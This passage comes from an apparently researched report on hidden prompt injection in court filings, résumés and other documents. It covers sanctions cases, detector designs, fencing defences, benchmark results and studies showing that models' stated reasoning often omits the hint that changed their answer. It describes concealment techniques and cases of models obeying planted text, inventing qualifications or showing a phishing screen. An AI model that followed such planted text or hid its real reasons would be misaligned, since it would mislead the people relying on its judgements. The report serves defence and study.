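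Spader sanctioned him on 6 August, in what Bush and Gray believe is the first American decision of its kind. Berman (2026) quotes the reasoning at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. The decision starts from the premise that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, and that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A hidden instruction adds a second message, which the opponent can't see or answer.

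Spader compares this to ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. Courts forbid such contact because people who want to influence a decision must do so openly and on the record. He also imagines a party who has an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. Elliott could have written visibly about the court's possible use of AI, and Spader treats the decision to hide the words as evidence of a bad purpose.

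Spader also had no rule that mentioned the practice. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI, but it requires people to verify what a tool produces, so it did not cover Elliott's tampering with what a tool would read. Spader relied instead on the older duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings. He found no American precedent, so he cited the Parauapebas judgment.

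Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instruction could not have affected the ruling. Spader answered that "the wrong lies in the attempt". A concealed falsehood is improper even if its target never reads it, and Elliott's text was aimed at any tool that any reader, including the opponent's lawyers, might use.

Spader does use AI in other ways, and he translated the Brazilian judgment with Google's Gemini and checked his authorities with AI features in Westlaw, a legal database. Neither use involved giving a party's filing to a model. A judge who translated a party's foreign-language exhibit this way would be exposed to any instructions the party had hidden in it.

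As a sanction, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but allowed the lawsuit to continue. Elliott must now file on paper and in person, which Spader considered the narrowest measure that would reliably work.

### How far the comparison with secret contact goes

Planted text is in one respect worse than a private letter to a judge. The judge can disclose a letter and let the other side reply, but she can't do this with an instruction that she doesn't know her software has read.

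The comparison is weaker when the target is the opponent's software. If an opponent's assistant had followed the Parauapebas instruction, the defence would have been weakened without any contact with the person deciding the case, which is closer to tampering with the other side's papers. Spader's first premise, that a filing should contain only what its reader can see, covers both situations and is probably the better basis for a general rule.

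Punishing the attempt also has practical advantages. A person who plants text can't control whether anyone runs the file through AI, so a rule that required an effect would make guilt depend on luck. It would also force a court to reveal which tools it uses and test them in every case. Punishing the attempt can penalize conduct that harmed nobody, but both judges took account of this when they chose the penalty.

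An opponent who wants other remedies still has to show what the planted text did. Brazilian courts have also classed the practice as bad-faith litigation, the label that the Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) endorses. Sagin explains that this allows the other side to claim compensation for its losses. Proof that planted text had contaminated a decision would also raise the question of whether the decision was void.

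### The audit defence

Elliott told the court that he was a citizen auditing its AI systems. He wanted to find out whether anyone was reading his filings, because some of the court's orders contained only the word "DENIED". He said a copying mistake had put the text in one document and the later messages were jokes. Spader did not find this credible, and called Elliott's decision to continue after notice of the hearing "stunning".

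Elliott developed the argument in an email to the news site 404 Media. According to its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he claimed that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system encountered it and the audit succeeded by confirming that AI had processed the document.

His own case disproves the first half, because the court found the text without using AI. The second half omits the most important outcome, in which a system follows the instruction and helps him win a motion he should have lost, so the audit harms his opponent.

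It would also have been a poor test, because Elliott could see the court's rulings but not any AI summary behind them. A favourable ruling would have looked the same whether it came from the hidden text, the merits or a judge's mistake. If an AI system had read the instruction and ignored it, he would have had no way to know. Even a neutral marker like ICML's odd phrases would probably have failed, because a court doesn't normally send litigants its working notes.

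Elliott's argument contains a fair complaint. A one-word denial gives a litigant no sign that anyone has considered his case, and people who represent themselves may reasonably want to know whether software is involved. Elliott could have asked that openly. He also has a point about the sanction's limits. He told 404 Media that very light grey text could survive on a paper filing that a clerk later scans. The order does block the white text he used, because a printer puts no ink on the page for it.

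### ChatGPT's decision on the same motion

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the matter. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it, and that the text raised a concern about credibility and professionalism.

This agrees with Lian and colleagues' result for ChatGPT 4o, which resisted all their planted instructions. But 404 Media describes only one test of one motion, with no comparison to a copy without the planted text, so the test can't show whether that text changed the AI's response. The clerk and the judge had both refused what Elliott wanted, and a request that weak might fail even if the planted text had some influence.

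ChatGPT's account of its own reasoning is not good evidence either. Claude Opus usually gave Paeng a similar assurance but still rated the earbuds lower. Given ChatGPT's remark about credibility, the text may likewise have made its response less favorable to Elliott, which would also be a steering effect, but in the opposite direction from the one he wanted. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT discussed the text in answer to a direct question, which an unsuspecting clerk would have no reason to ask.

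### Two fines at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

The STF's first case began when its technology staff alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal over a public-sector job. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the text was more than 400 words long, argued for the appeal and suggested the result. When voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. The court imposed that fine and notified the bar and federal prosecutors.

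The lawyer admitted planting the text. He said his client had not known about it and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his point. Zanin said he does not use AI in his analysis, so this fine, like Elliott's sanction, punished an attempt that could not have changed his vote. The comparison with secret contact fits especially well here because the hidden passages contained arguments as well as orders. If any of those arguments went beyond the visible appeal, the other side had no chance to answer them.

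The second case is less clear. Maia (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, that Moraes had fined a defence lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer's client was charged over the attacks of 8 January 2023 in Brasília. Maria Shield, the security module of the STF's AI platform, had found a command in the header of a petition telling the system to refuse all GPT commands. According to Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*, the court's technical staff classed it as a possible attempt to bypass security or override a model's instructions.

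This command did not ask for a favourable result. A tool that followed it might produce nothing, and someone would then have to read the petition without the tool's help. Moraes nevertheless held that hidden commands meant to influence decisions or get around AI models offend the dignity of justice. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports that the lawyer has appealed and says he did not know the command was there. Moraes had already rejected that explanation. Estado de Minas notes that such commands can come from downloaded templates or other people's drafts, though its article also promotes a company's detection tool. A lawyer is responsible for checking what he signs, but carelessly reusing a template is different from trying to deceive a court.

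### Caught attempts and unseen successes

*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. RedeTV! reports 83 cases across Brazil's courts, citing a TV Globo investigation broadcast ten days earlier. The counts may overlap, and both depend on how many files people have searched and how well.

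People and software found these texts by examining the files, not by working back from a suspicious summary or ruling. Spader noticed white space on a page, a bank's lawyers checked an appeal, and software at the STF flagged a header. If an instruction succeeded, the summary would look ordinary and the judge would have no reason to go back to the document. The hidden words would remain in the file, where a later search could still uncover them, as happened in São Paulo with words that had been there since the previous year.

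To prove that hidden instructions in a filing had worked, an investigator who found them would still need to know whether anyone had given the file to an AI system, what the system produced, what it would have produced from a clean copy, and whether the judge relied on the output. The reports on these cases describe no comparison with a clean copy. The 11 decided cases that lawyers took to the STJ would be an obvious place to start, if the court kept records of what its tools did.

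The closest demonstration of hidden text working against a legal product is a December 2025 security test that Jones Walker describes. Researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for lawyers. When they asked for direct quotations from the document, Vincent showed a fake login screen that would have sent a user's password to an attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Vincent followed the hidden text, but the task was stealing a password, so the test doesn't show that hidden text can slant a legal tool's summary.

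Judges can punish an attempt to steer an AI with hidden text as long as they have the text and know who is responsible for it. They therefore have little reason to find out whether planted text has ever changed a ruling.

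## Why the person overseeing the system does not see it

The usual reassurance about a decision-support system is that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Planted text can still change a decision if the overseer doesn't notice it and follows the advice. The argument that this will often happen has five premises:

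1. The overseer looks at the rendered page, while the model receives the extracted text.
2. A steered output looks ordinary, and nobody sees the output that the clean document would have produced.
3. The reasons a model gives may leave out the text that changed its answer.
4. People tend to follow the advice.
5. The overall results barely change, so a later check of the totals finds nothing.

An overseer can fail to see the planted words because they are hidden from the rendered page. Even when the words are in ordinary black type, she can see them and not realise that they changed the recommendation.

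### Words that aren't on the page

Planted text may be barely visible to a human reader. The detector Zhang and colleagues built for hireEZ flags type smaller than 4 points and passages whose ink covers less than 1.5 per cent of their area. It also flags text whose colour is within 15 units of the background, on a scale where black and white are about 442 apart.

Recruiters could expose much of the hidden text in a résumé by selecting everything in the file, but they work quickly and are unlikely to check every file. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

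In the Connecticut case, Judge Spader did find the hidden text, because he noticed odd white space on a printed page. But he was reading the motion himself, and employers buy screening software largely to avoid reading every document that closely. Even a close reader could miss white text at the end of a half-empty page, where it would leave no suspicious gap.

We can't tell from known discoveries how often people miss hidden text, because nobody can count the documents in which it went unnoticed. Sometimes there is nothing left to find, as when an assistant relies on a memory planted by a web page the user closed weeks earlier.

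### One output and nothing to compare it with

To see how planted text changed a recommendation, the overseer would have to compare the system's output with and without that text, but they receive only one output. Running the system again doesn't help, because the planted text is still in the document. Zhu and colleagues tested a hidden request for praise and found that it raised the average rating only slightly, so an editor who receives a rating of 7 can't tell whether the paper contained the request.

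A high score is also weak evidence that an applicant planted text. Suppose that 1 per cent of applicants plant text, that half of them get the top score, and that 10 per cent of honest applicants get it too. If a recruiter investigated every top score, about 19 out of 20 would belong to honest applicants.

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) gives an example of a steered recommendation that reads like an ordinary one. Wirth asked two versions of the Qwen 3 30B model to recommend one of three invented candidates for a data science job in Mannheim. One was a standard model and the other a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The strongest candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The weakest, Jonas Becker, had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier.

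The standard and reasoning versions of the model both chose the strongest candidate when the CVs contained no hidden instructions. Wirth then hid an instruction in Becker's CV to select him and portray the others negatively, and both versions recommended Becker. The standard version said he had Python experience, which his CV didn't mention. The reasoning version argued that Becker, as a native German speaker, was the only candidate who would integrate smoothly, and it called the strongest candidate's research too narrow. It invented no technical skills. A recruiter can check the Python claim against the CV, but the argument about cultural fit is an opinion she might share.

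Wirth's experiment also shows how an overseer could notice the effect. The job required at least a master's degree, so anyone who opened Becker's CV would see that he didn't qualify. When Wirth hid more complicated instructions to present Becker's weaknesses as strengths, the reasoning model wrote that his basic SQL skills had been "reframed as" efficient data architecture, which revealed the instruction. These are individual outputs from one model family, and Wirth did not measure how often such mistakes occur. They suggest that an overseer has a fair chance of noticing when planted text promotes an unqualified person, but much less chance when it favors one of two good candidates, because no fact on the page contradicts the recommendation.

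### Reasons that leave out the cause

The overseer could ask the model to explain its recommendation. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

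Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another put it in a tag that looked like the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

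These higher figures don't prove that models have become more open about the hints they use. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his standard for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the grading method. For the professor hint, a method that looked first for keywords counted the hint as acknowledged in 97.3 per cent of cases. An AI judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9 per cent. A model can therefore mention a planted claim in passing while giving other reasons for its conclusion.

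An overseer often sees only the model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where the model had given the answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to that hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
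| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answer left out the hint in about two-thirds of cases. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned it, while about 80 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's did. Some omissions may be harmless, because the prompt told the model to select one answer, and a short reply has less room for explanation than a hiring summary. The keyword lists also contained common words such as "source" and "pattern", so some apparent acknowledgements may be coincidences.

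The hints were part of the question, not hidden in a third party's document, so these rates don't predict how often a screening system would report planted text. *Lie to Me* cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern applies to résumés, a model would be more likely to report an order to cheat than a plausible list of skills. Most of the planted text in the hireEZ data consisted of such lists.

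*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when nobody has added a hint. This was less common in reasoning models than in others, but still occurred.

Some models report planted text, as Teo and colleagues' review system occasionally did. But in Paeng's earbud test, Claude Opus 4.6 reported it only when required to check for it, so an overseer would have needed to suspect a problem before she could find out about it.

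Reading the full reasoning would help in some cases. Wirth's reasoning model wrote "We must reframe Jonas as the best fit" before it produced its polished recommendation. But the product would have to show this text, and the overseer would need time to read it. In Young's tests, the median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens per multiple-choice question.

### When the explanation is accurate

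Even an accurate explanation of a recommendation may not expose planted text. A model that receives only extracted text has no information about which words were white. If a hidden skills list includes Java, the model's explanation can accurately give Java as one reason for recommending the applicant, and the recruiter will assume the skill is visible somewhere on the page.

She could catch this by comparing the recommendation with the résumé. The table shows what she could learn from each check, assuming she reads carefully.

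| Planted text | Reading the page | Comparing the recommendation with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order | Usually finds nothing | Can expose invented facts, but not a slanted opinion |
| Hidden claim | Usually finds nothing | Can expose a skill that isn't on the page, if the recommendation mentions it |
| Visible order | Finds the order | Can expose invented facts, but not a slanted opinion |
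| Visible claim | Finds the claim, which may look like ordinary self-promotion | Finds no mismatch, because the page contains the claim |

A visible claim can be harder to catch in the output than a hidden one, because the recommendation matches what the reader sees on the page. The recruiter can read and ignore a sentence that calls an applicant exceptionally well qualified, but she can't remove its effect from the ranking. If the sentence has lifted one of ten equal candidates to the top, as it did in one of Baxi and colleagues' tests, she has no way to know that the candidate belonged in the middle.

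### How closely people follow the advice

This would matter little if overseers formed their own opinions and used the AI's advice only as a check. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this when the advice is racially biased. They analysed data from 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were members of the public rather than professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience.

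Each participant completed four hiring tasks. In each, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

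Participants who chose only qualified candidates had to pick either two white candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often they chose two white candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendation | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
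| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, the participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. With severe bias, they resisted slightly but still followed the AI about 90 per cent of the time.

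The 90 per cent figure makes the effect on each candidate look larger than it was, because participants had to choose three of the four qualified people. Without advice, each of the four had about a 75 per cent chance of an interview. With severely biased advice, the chance rose to about 95 per cent for each favoured candidate and fell to about 55 per cent for each of the others, which is still a large difference between equally qualified people.

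Doubting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4 per cent on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 per cent when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias when it is obvious. Planted text favours whoever wrote it, so it needn't follow any pattern that an overseer has learned to distrust. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

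These results apply best to close decisions. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lead participants to a worse choice. Because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept someone like Wirth's Jonas Becker. It does suggest that some wouldn't notice he was unqualified, since participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 tasks (15 per cent) without any encouragement from the AI. The researchers excluded those tasks from the analysis. Participants had about 48 seconds per résumé, more than the median of 31 seconds in the study of software recruiters. But a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may take more care than someone paid $8.65 for an online study.

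### Recruiters who corrected their AI

The best evidence against this premise comes from professional recruiters doing real work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use or skip that list, then search the database themselves.

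Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. On jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, automatically contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The candidates recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. The candidates they then found in their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. The two groups together had a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list.

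These recruiters did not copy the AI, but they had advantages that many overseers lack. They viewed about 106 CVs per job on average and could find candidates the software had left out. The AI's bias also affected thousands of recommendations in the same direction, whereas one planted sentence affects a single applicant and leaves no general pattern to correct. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so differences between jobs may explain some of the results.

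Together, the two studies suggest that an overseer is more independent when she has her own way of finding and judging candidates. Experience alone may not be enough. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using higher-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

People also have a sensible reason to follow a system's advice. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a research survey that concluded expert judgement is almost never better than a mechanical rule. If an employer's system is usually right, a recruiter who overrides it whenever she feels unsure may make worse decisions overall. People who plant text exploit trust that the system may otherwise deserve.

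### One extra pass among 160

The effect of planted text is usually too small to notice in an organisation's overall results. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants plant text that raises their scores by 0.35 points, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Without any planted text, about 159 of the 1,000 would pass. The planted text raises the expected number of passes among the ten from about 1.6 to 2.6, so the total rises from about 159 to 160.

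If each pool of 1,000 applicants is a random sample, the number who pass has a standard deviation of nearly 12, which is much larger than one extra pass. To distinguish one extra pass per pool from chance, an auditor would need about 540 pools, or 540,000 applicants, even if she knew the normal pass rate exactly. Even if the planted text always worked, it would add only about eight passes to each pool, which is still within normal variation.

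When the number of interviews is fixed, the person overseeing the system can't detect planted text from the total. An employer that always interviews 160 people will interview 160 whether or not someone plants text. The only difference is that an honest applicant just above the cutoff loses her place, and she has no way to find out why.

The effect is much easier to measure once someone has identified the files that contain planted text. In this example, 26 per cent of those applicants pass instead of 16 per cent, and about 80 of them would be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If 1 per cent of applications contain planted text, that means collecting about 8,000 applications, compared with 540,000 when the files haven't been identified. The comparison could still mislead if applicants who plant text are weaker or stronger candidates than the rest. It also depends on finding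 the text, which a recruiter reading the rendered page usually can't do.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a safeguard for high-risk AI systems, which include tools that screen job applicants or help judges interpret facts and law. The article's opening, reproduced in DATUREX's *Human oversight*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output, intervene and stop the system.

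The overseer's powers under Article 14 are useful only if she has a reason to use them. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could ignore the AI at any time, but they mostly followed it. An overseer who can reject a recommendation won't do so when the summary looks normal. Article 14 therefore protects people better from a system that visibly malfunctions than from one that gives a plausible but steered answer.

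*EU AI Act human oversight* points out that Article 14(4)(b) of the Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Awareness of this bias is probably not enough to prevent it, since participants who dismissed the AI's advice still followed it in some conditions. The University of Washington reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but none of the individual comparisons behind that result was statistically significant in the paper. Training about racial stereotypes would also do little to help a recruiter notice white text in a résumé.

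The strictest rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications. If hiring had the same rule, two recruiters who both relied on the AI's ranking could make the same mistake. The second recruiter would add real protection only if she assessed the applicants without seeing the ranking.

Article 15 is more promising because it doesn't depend on the overseer noticing the attack. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities and alter their outputs. The attacks listed in the article include inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

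A hidden instruction in a résumé seems to fit that description. A visible claim is harder to classify because applicants are allowed to praise themselves in a résumé. A regulator would have to decide whether a model that gives this praise too much weight has a security vulnerability or is just inaccurate. Article 15 could cover either problem, but the developer would have to fix each one differently.

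Neither article yet applies to high-risk systems. An amending regulation postponing the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Shopping assistants and tools for reviewing academic papers are not on the Act's high-risk list, so the duties will not start to apply to most of them on either date.

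## What stops planted text from working

Some defences against planted text work even when the overseer can't see it. Software can remove hidden text before the model receives it, and developers can train models to resist orders in documents. Employers can retest a suspicious score or change what they ask applicants to submit. Most of these measures work best against hidden text or orders, and nearly all of them fail to stop a plausible claim in visible text.

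### Comparing the page with the file

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hireEZ, which has added both to its products. The cheaper one, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, first applies fixed rules to each piece of text in a PDF. It checks the type size, the contrast with the background, the amount of ink on the page and the variation in brightness across the area, because an area with almost no variation looks blank to a reader. About 2 per cent of résumés fail at least one check. The detector sends only the suspicious passages from those résumés to a language model, which classifies each as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flags a résumé if it contains at least one manipulative passage.

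The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer uses a model instead of rules to find hidden text. It turns every page into an image and gives the images and the extracted text to the model, which can process both. The model lists any words that are in the extracted text but not in the images, and assesses whether someone hid them deliberately.

The table compares the two detectors, using GPT-5 as the model, on the 62,029 résumés that both could process. "Known cases" are résumés in which at least one detector correctly found planted text. The researchers estimated from manual checks that there were about 724.

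| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Share of known cases found | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

The Analyzer is more precise but misses more. Many of its false alarms were hallucinations in which the model labeled visible text as missing from the page. It also tended to time out on résumés of more than 20 pages.

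The best way to combine the detectors depends on what the employer does with a flag. If the employer only removes the hidden text, it can act when either detector flags a file, because an applicant loses little if the software deletes a decorative header. If the employer might reject the applicant, it should require both detectors to agree and have a person check the file. Joint flags proved reliable in the manual checks, but requiring them would miss about 29 per cent of the known cases.

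Neither detector is designed to find text that a person can see. The fixed rules could miss the deceptive font in Li and colleagues' peer-review test, because the type looked normal. Comparing images with extracted text should work better against that trick, though Zhang and colleagues report no test of it. Both detectors pass the suspicious text to a language model, so an applicant could try to plant instructions for the detector itself.

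A simpler method is to give the screening model only the text that character-recognition software reads from an image of the page, so nobody has to judge why text was hidden. This depends on accurate character recognition, and very faint text could still get through if the software can read it but people can't.

### Why general detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained planted text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks, and PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether the text contains an attack. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be especially sensitive to planted instructions. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

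| Detector | Résumés flagged | Planted text caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | about 9,600 | 87 | about 9,500 |
| Flagging every résumé | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

DataSentinel flagged about 9,600 résumés, but only 87 of them contained planted text. Picking 9,600 of these résumés at random would catch 96 on average, so its flags were useless.

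PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised few false alarms but missed more than nine in ten of the résumés with planted text. They look for commands, but most hidden text in résumés consists of claims. Once software has extracted the words, a hidden list of programming tools looks just like a visible one. Résumés are also long, so a few planted words are easy to miss.

This test can't show how much better hireEZ's own two detectors are. The researchers took the 100 résumés with planted text from those that both detectors had already flagged, so each detector was bound to score 100 per cent on them.

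### Fencing off the applicant's text

In *ResumeShield*, published in September 2026, the independent researcher Jay Barach describes a free tool that combines filters with what he calls channel separation. The filters keep only the text a web browser would display, delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, and remove phrases on a list of known instructions. For channel separation, the tool puts the remaining text between two markers, and the employer instructs the model to treat everything between them as untrusted data and never follow instructions there. Before adding the markers, the tool deletes any copies already in the résumé to stop an applicant from ending the untrusted section early.

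Barach tested the tool on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. He delivered the instructions in nine ways, with eight documents for each. Half the instructions used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases meant to avoid the filter.

The detector caught hidden instructions more reliably than visible ones. It flagged all 64 documents that used background-coloured text, zero-size type, hidden or off-page elements, comments in the page's code, metadata, invisible characters or look-alike letters. It flagged four of the eight with an instruction in plain visible text, and the four it missed were all paraphrases. It raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 per cent.

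| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Removing known instructions | 44 |
| Keeping only displayed text | 24 |
| All the filters | 12 |
| Fence alone | 0 |
| Fence and filters | 0 |

Twelve attacks survived the filters, the same as the number of paraphrased instructions written in plain text, with invisible characters or with look-alike letters. Removing the invisible characters or replacing the look-alike letters leaves an ordinary sentence, and a list of known phrases can't recognise new wording.

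The two zeros result from an assumption. Barach's screener was a program he wrote, not a language model. It always follows instructions outside the fence and never those inside it, so the test shows what a perfect fence would achieve. He acknowledges that real models will only partly respect a fence. Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, kept following planted instructions in Roy and colleagues' tests even when the prompt marked the résumé as outside material. Barach's tool also can't yet process PDFs or word-processor files, which limits its use in hiring.

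*ResumeShield* also argues that applicants face a dilemma, because software can detect a hidden instruction and people can notice a visible one. If a visible instruction earns a high score that leads a recruiter to open the résumé, she can read the instruction herself. But its visibility offers little protection if she sees only the AI's summary. Applicants who make claims instead of giving instructions don't face this dilemma, because recruiters expect claims on a résumé.

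Developers can also limit which decisions each document can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes map-reduce as one suitable design for a résumé-screening assistant. In this design, the system processes each document separately and then combines the results. If each result is only a score, an applicant's planted text can't lower her rivals' scores. It can still raise her own, which may be enough to get her an interview that would have gone to someone else.

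### How well current models resist

Inside the model, the main defence is still the instruction hierarchy. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, including how well it resists planted instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces one card's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* added a public record of the company's own tests of newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi.

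| Model | Attacks succeed within 15 attempts | Results from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

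The July and December results may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's tracker lists a second version of the benchmark, but the differences within each group are still large. iAfrica reports that models anyone can download and run were generally more vulnerable. A hospital or employer that runs its own model to keep records private could therefore have less protection against planted instructions.

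*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's October figures, the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against the models in the table, because OpenAI uses a different measure. VentureBeat reports that the older GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 per cent on OpenAI's test of known attacks, but on Gray Swan's benchmark attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8 per cent of the time.

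Safeguards in the product around the model also help. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running Opus 4.8 about 31 per cent of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds a screening tool on the same model may not have the same safeguards.

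Attackers who can adapt their text and keep trying have often broken published defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks. Job applicants usually submit one file and receive no score, so the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant to them. For Opus 5, that rate was 0.2 per cent.

But these tests count only hijacked actions, so they miss slanted judgements. In a contest Gray Swan ran to collect such attacks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the AI agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. A planted sentence that raised a job candidate's score from 6.9 to 7.1 would count as a failed attack, even if it got her an interview.

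Liu and colleagues' document tests suggest that planted text may slant a model's judgement much more easily than it can make the model follow orders. In those tests, a false claim of authority usually worked on GPT-5.6. Resistance to orders also doesn't stop a model from crediting an applicant with a skill listed in white text.

### Scoring with and without the suspect text

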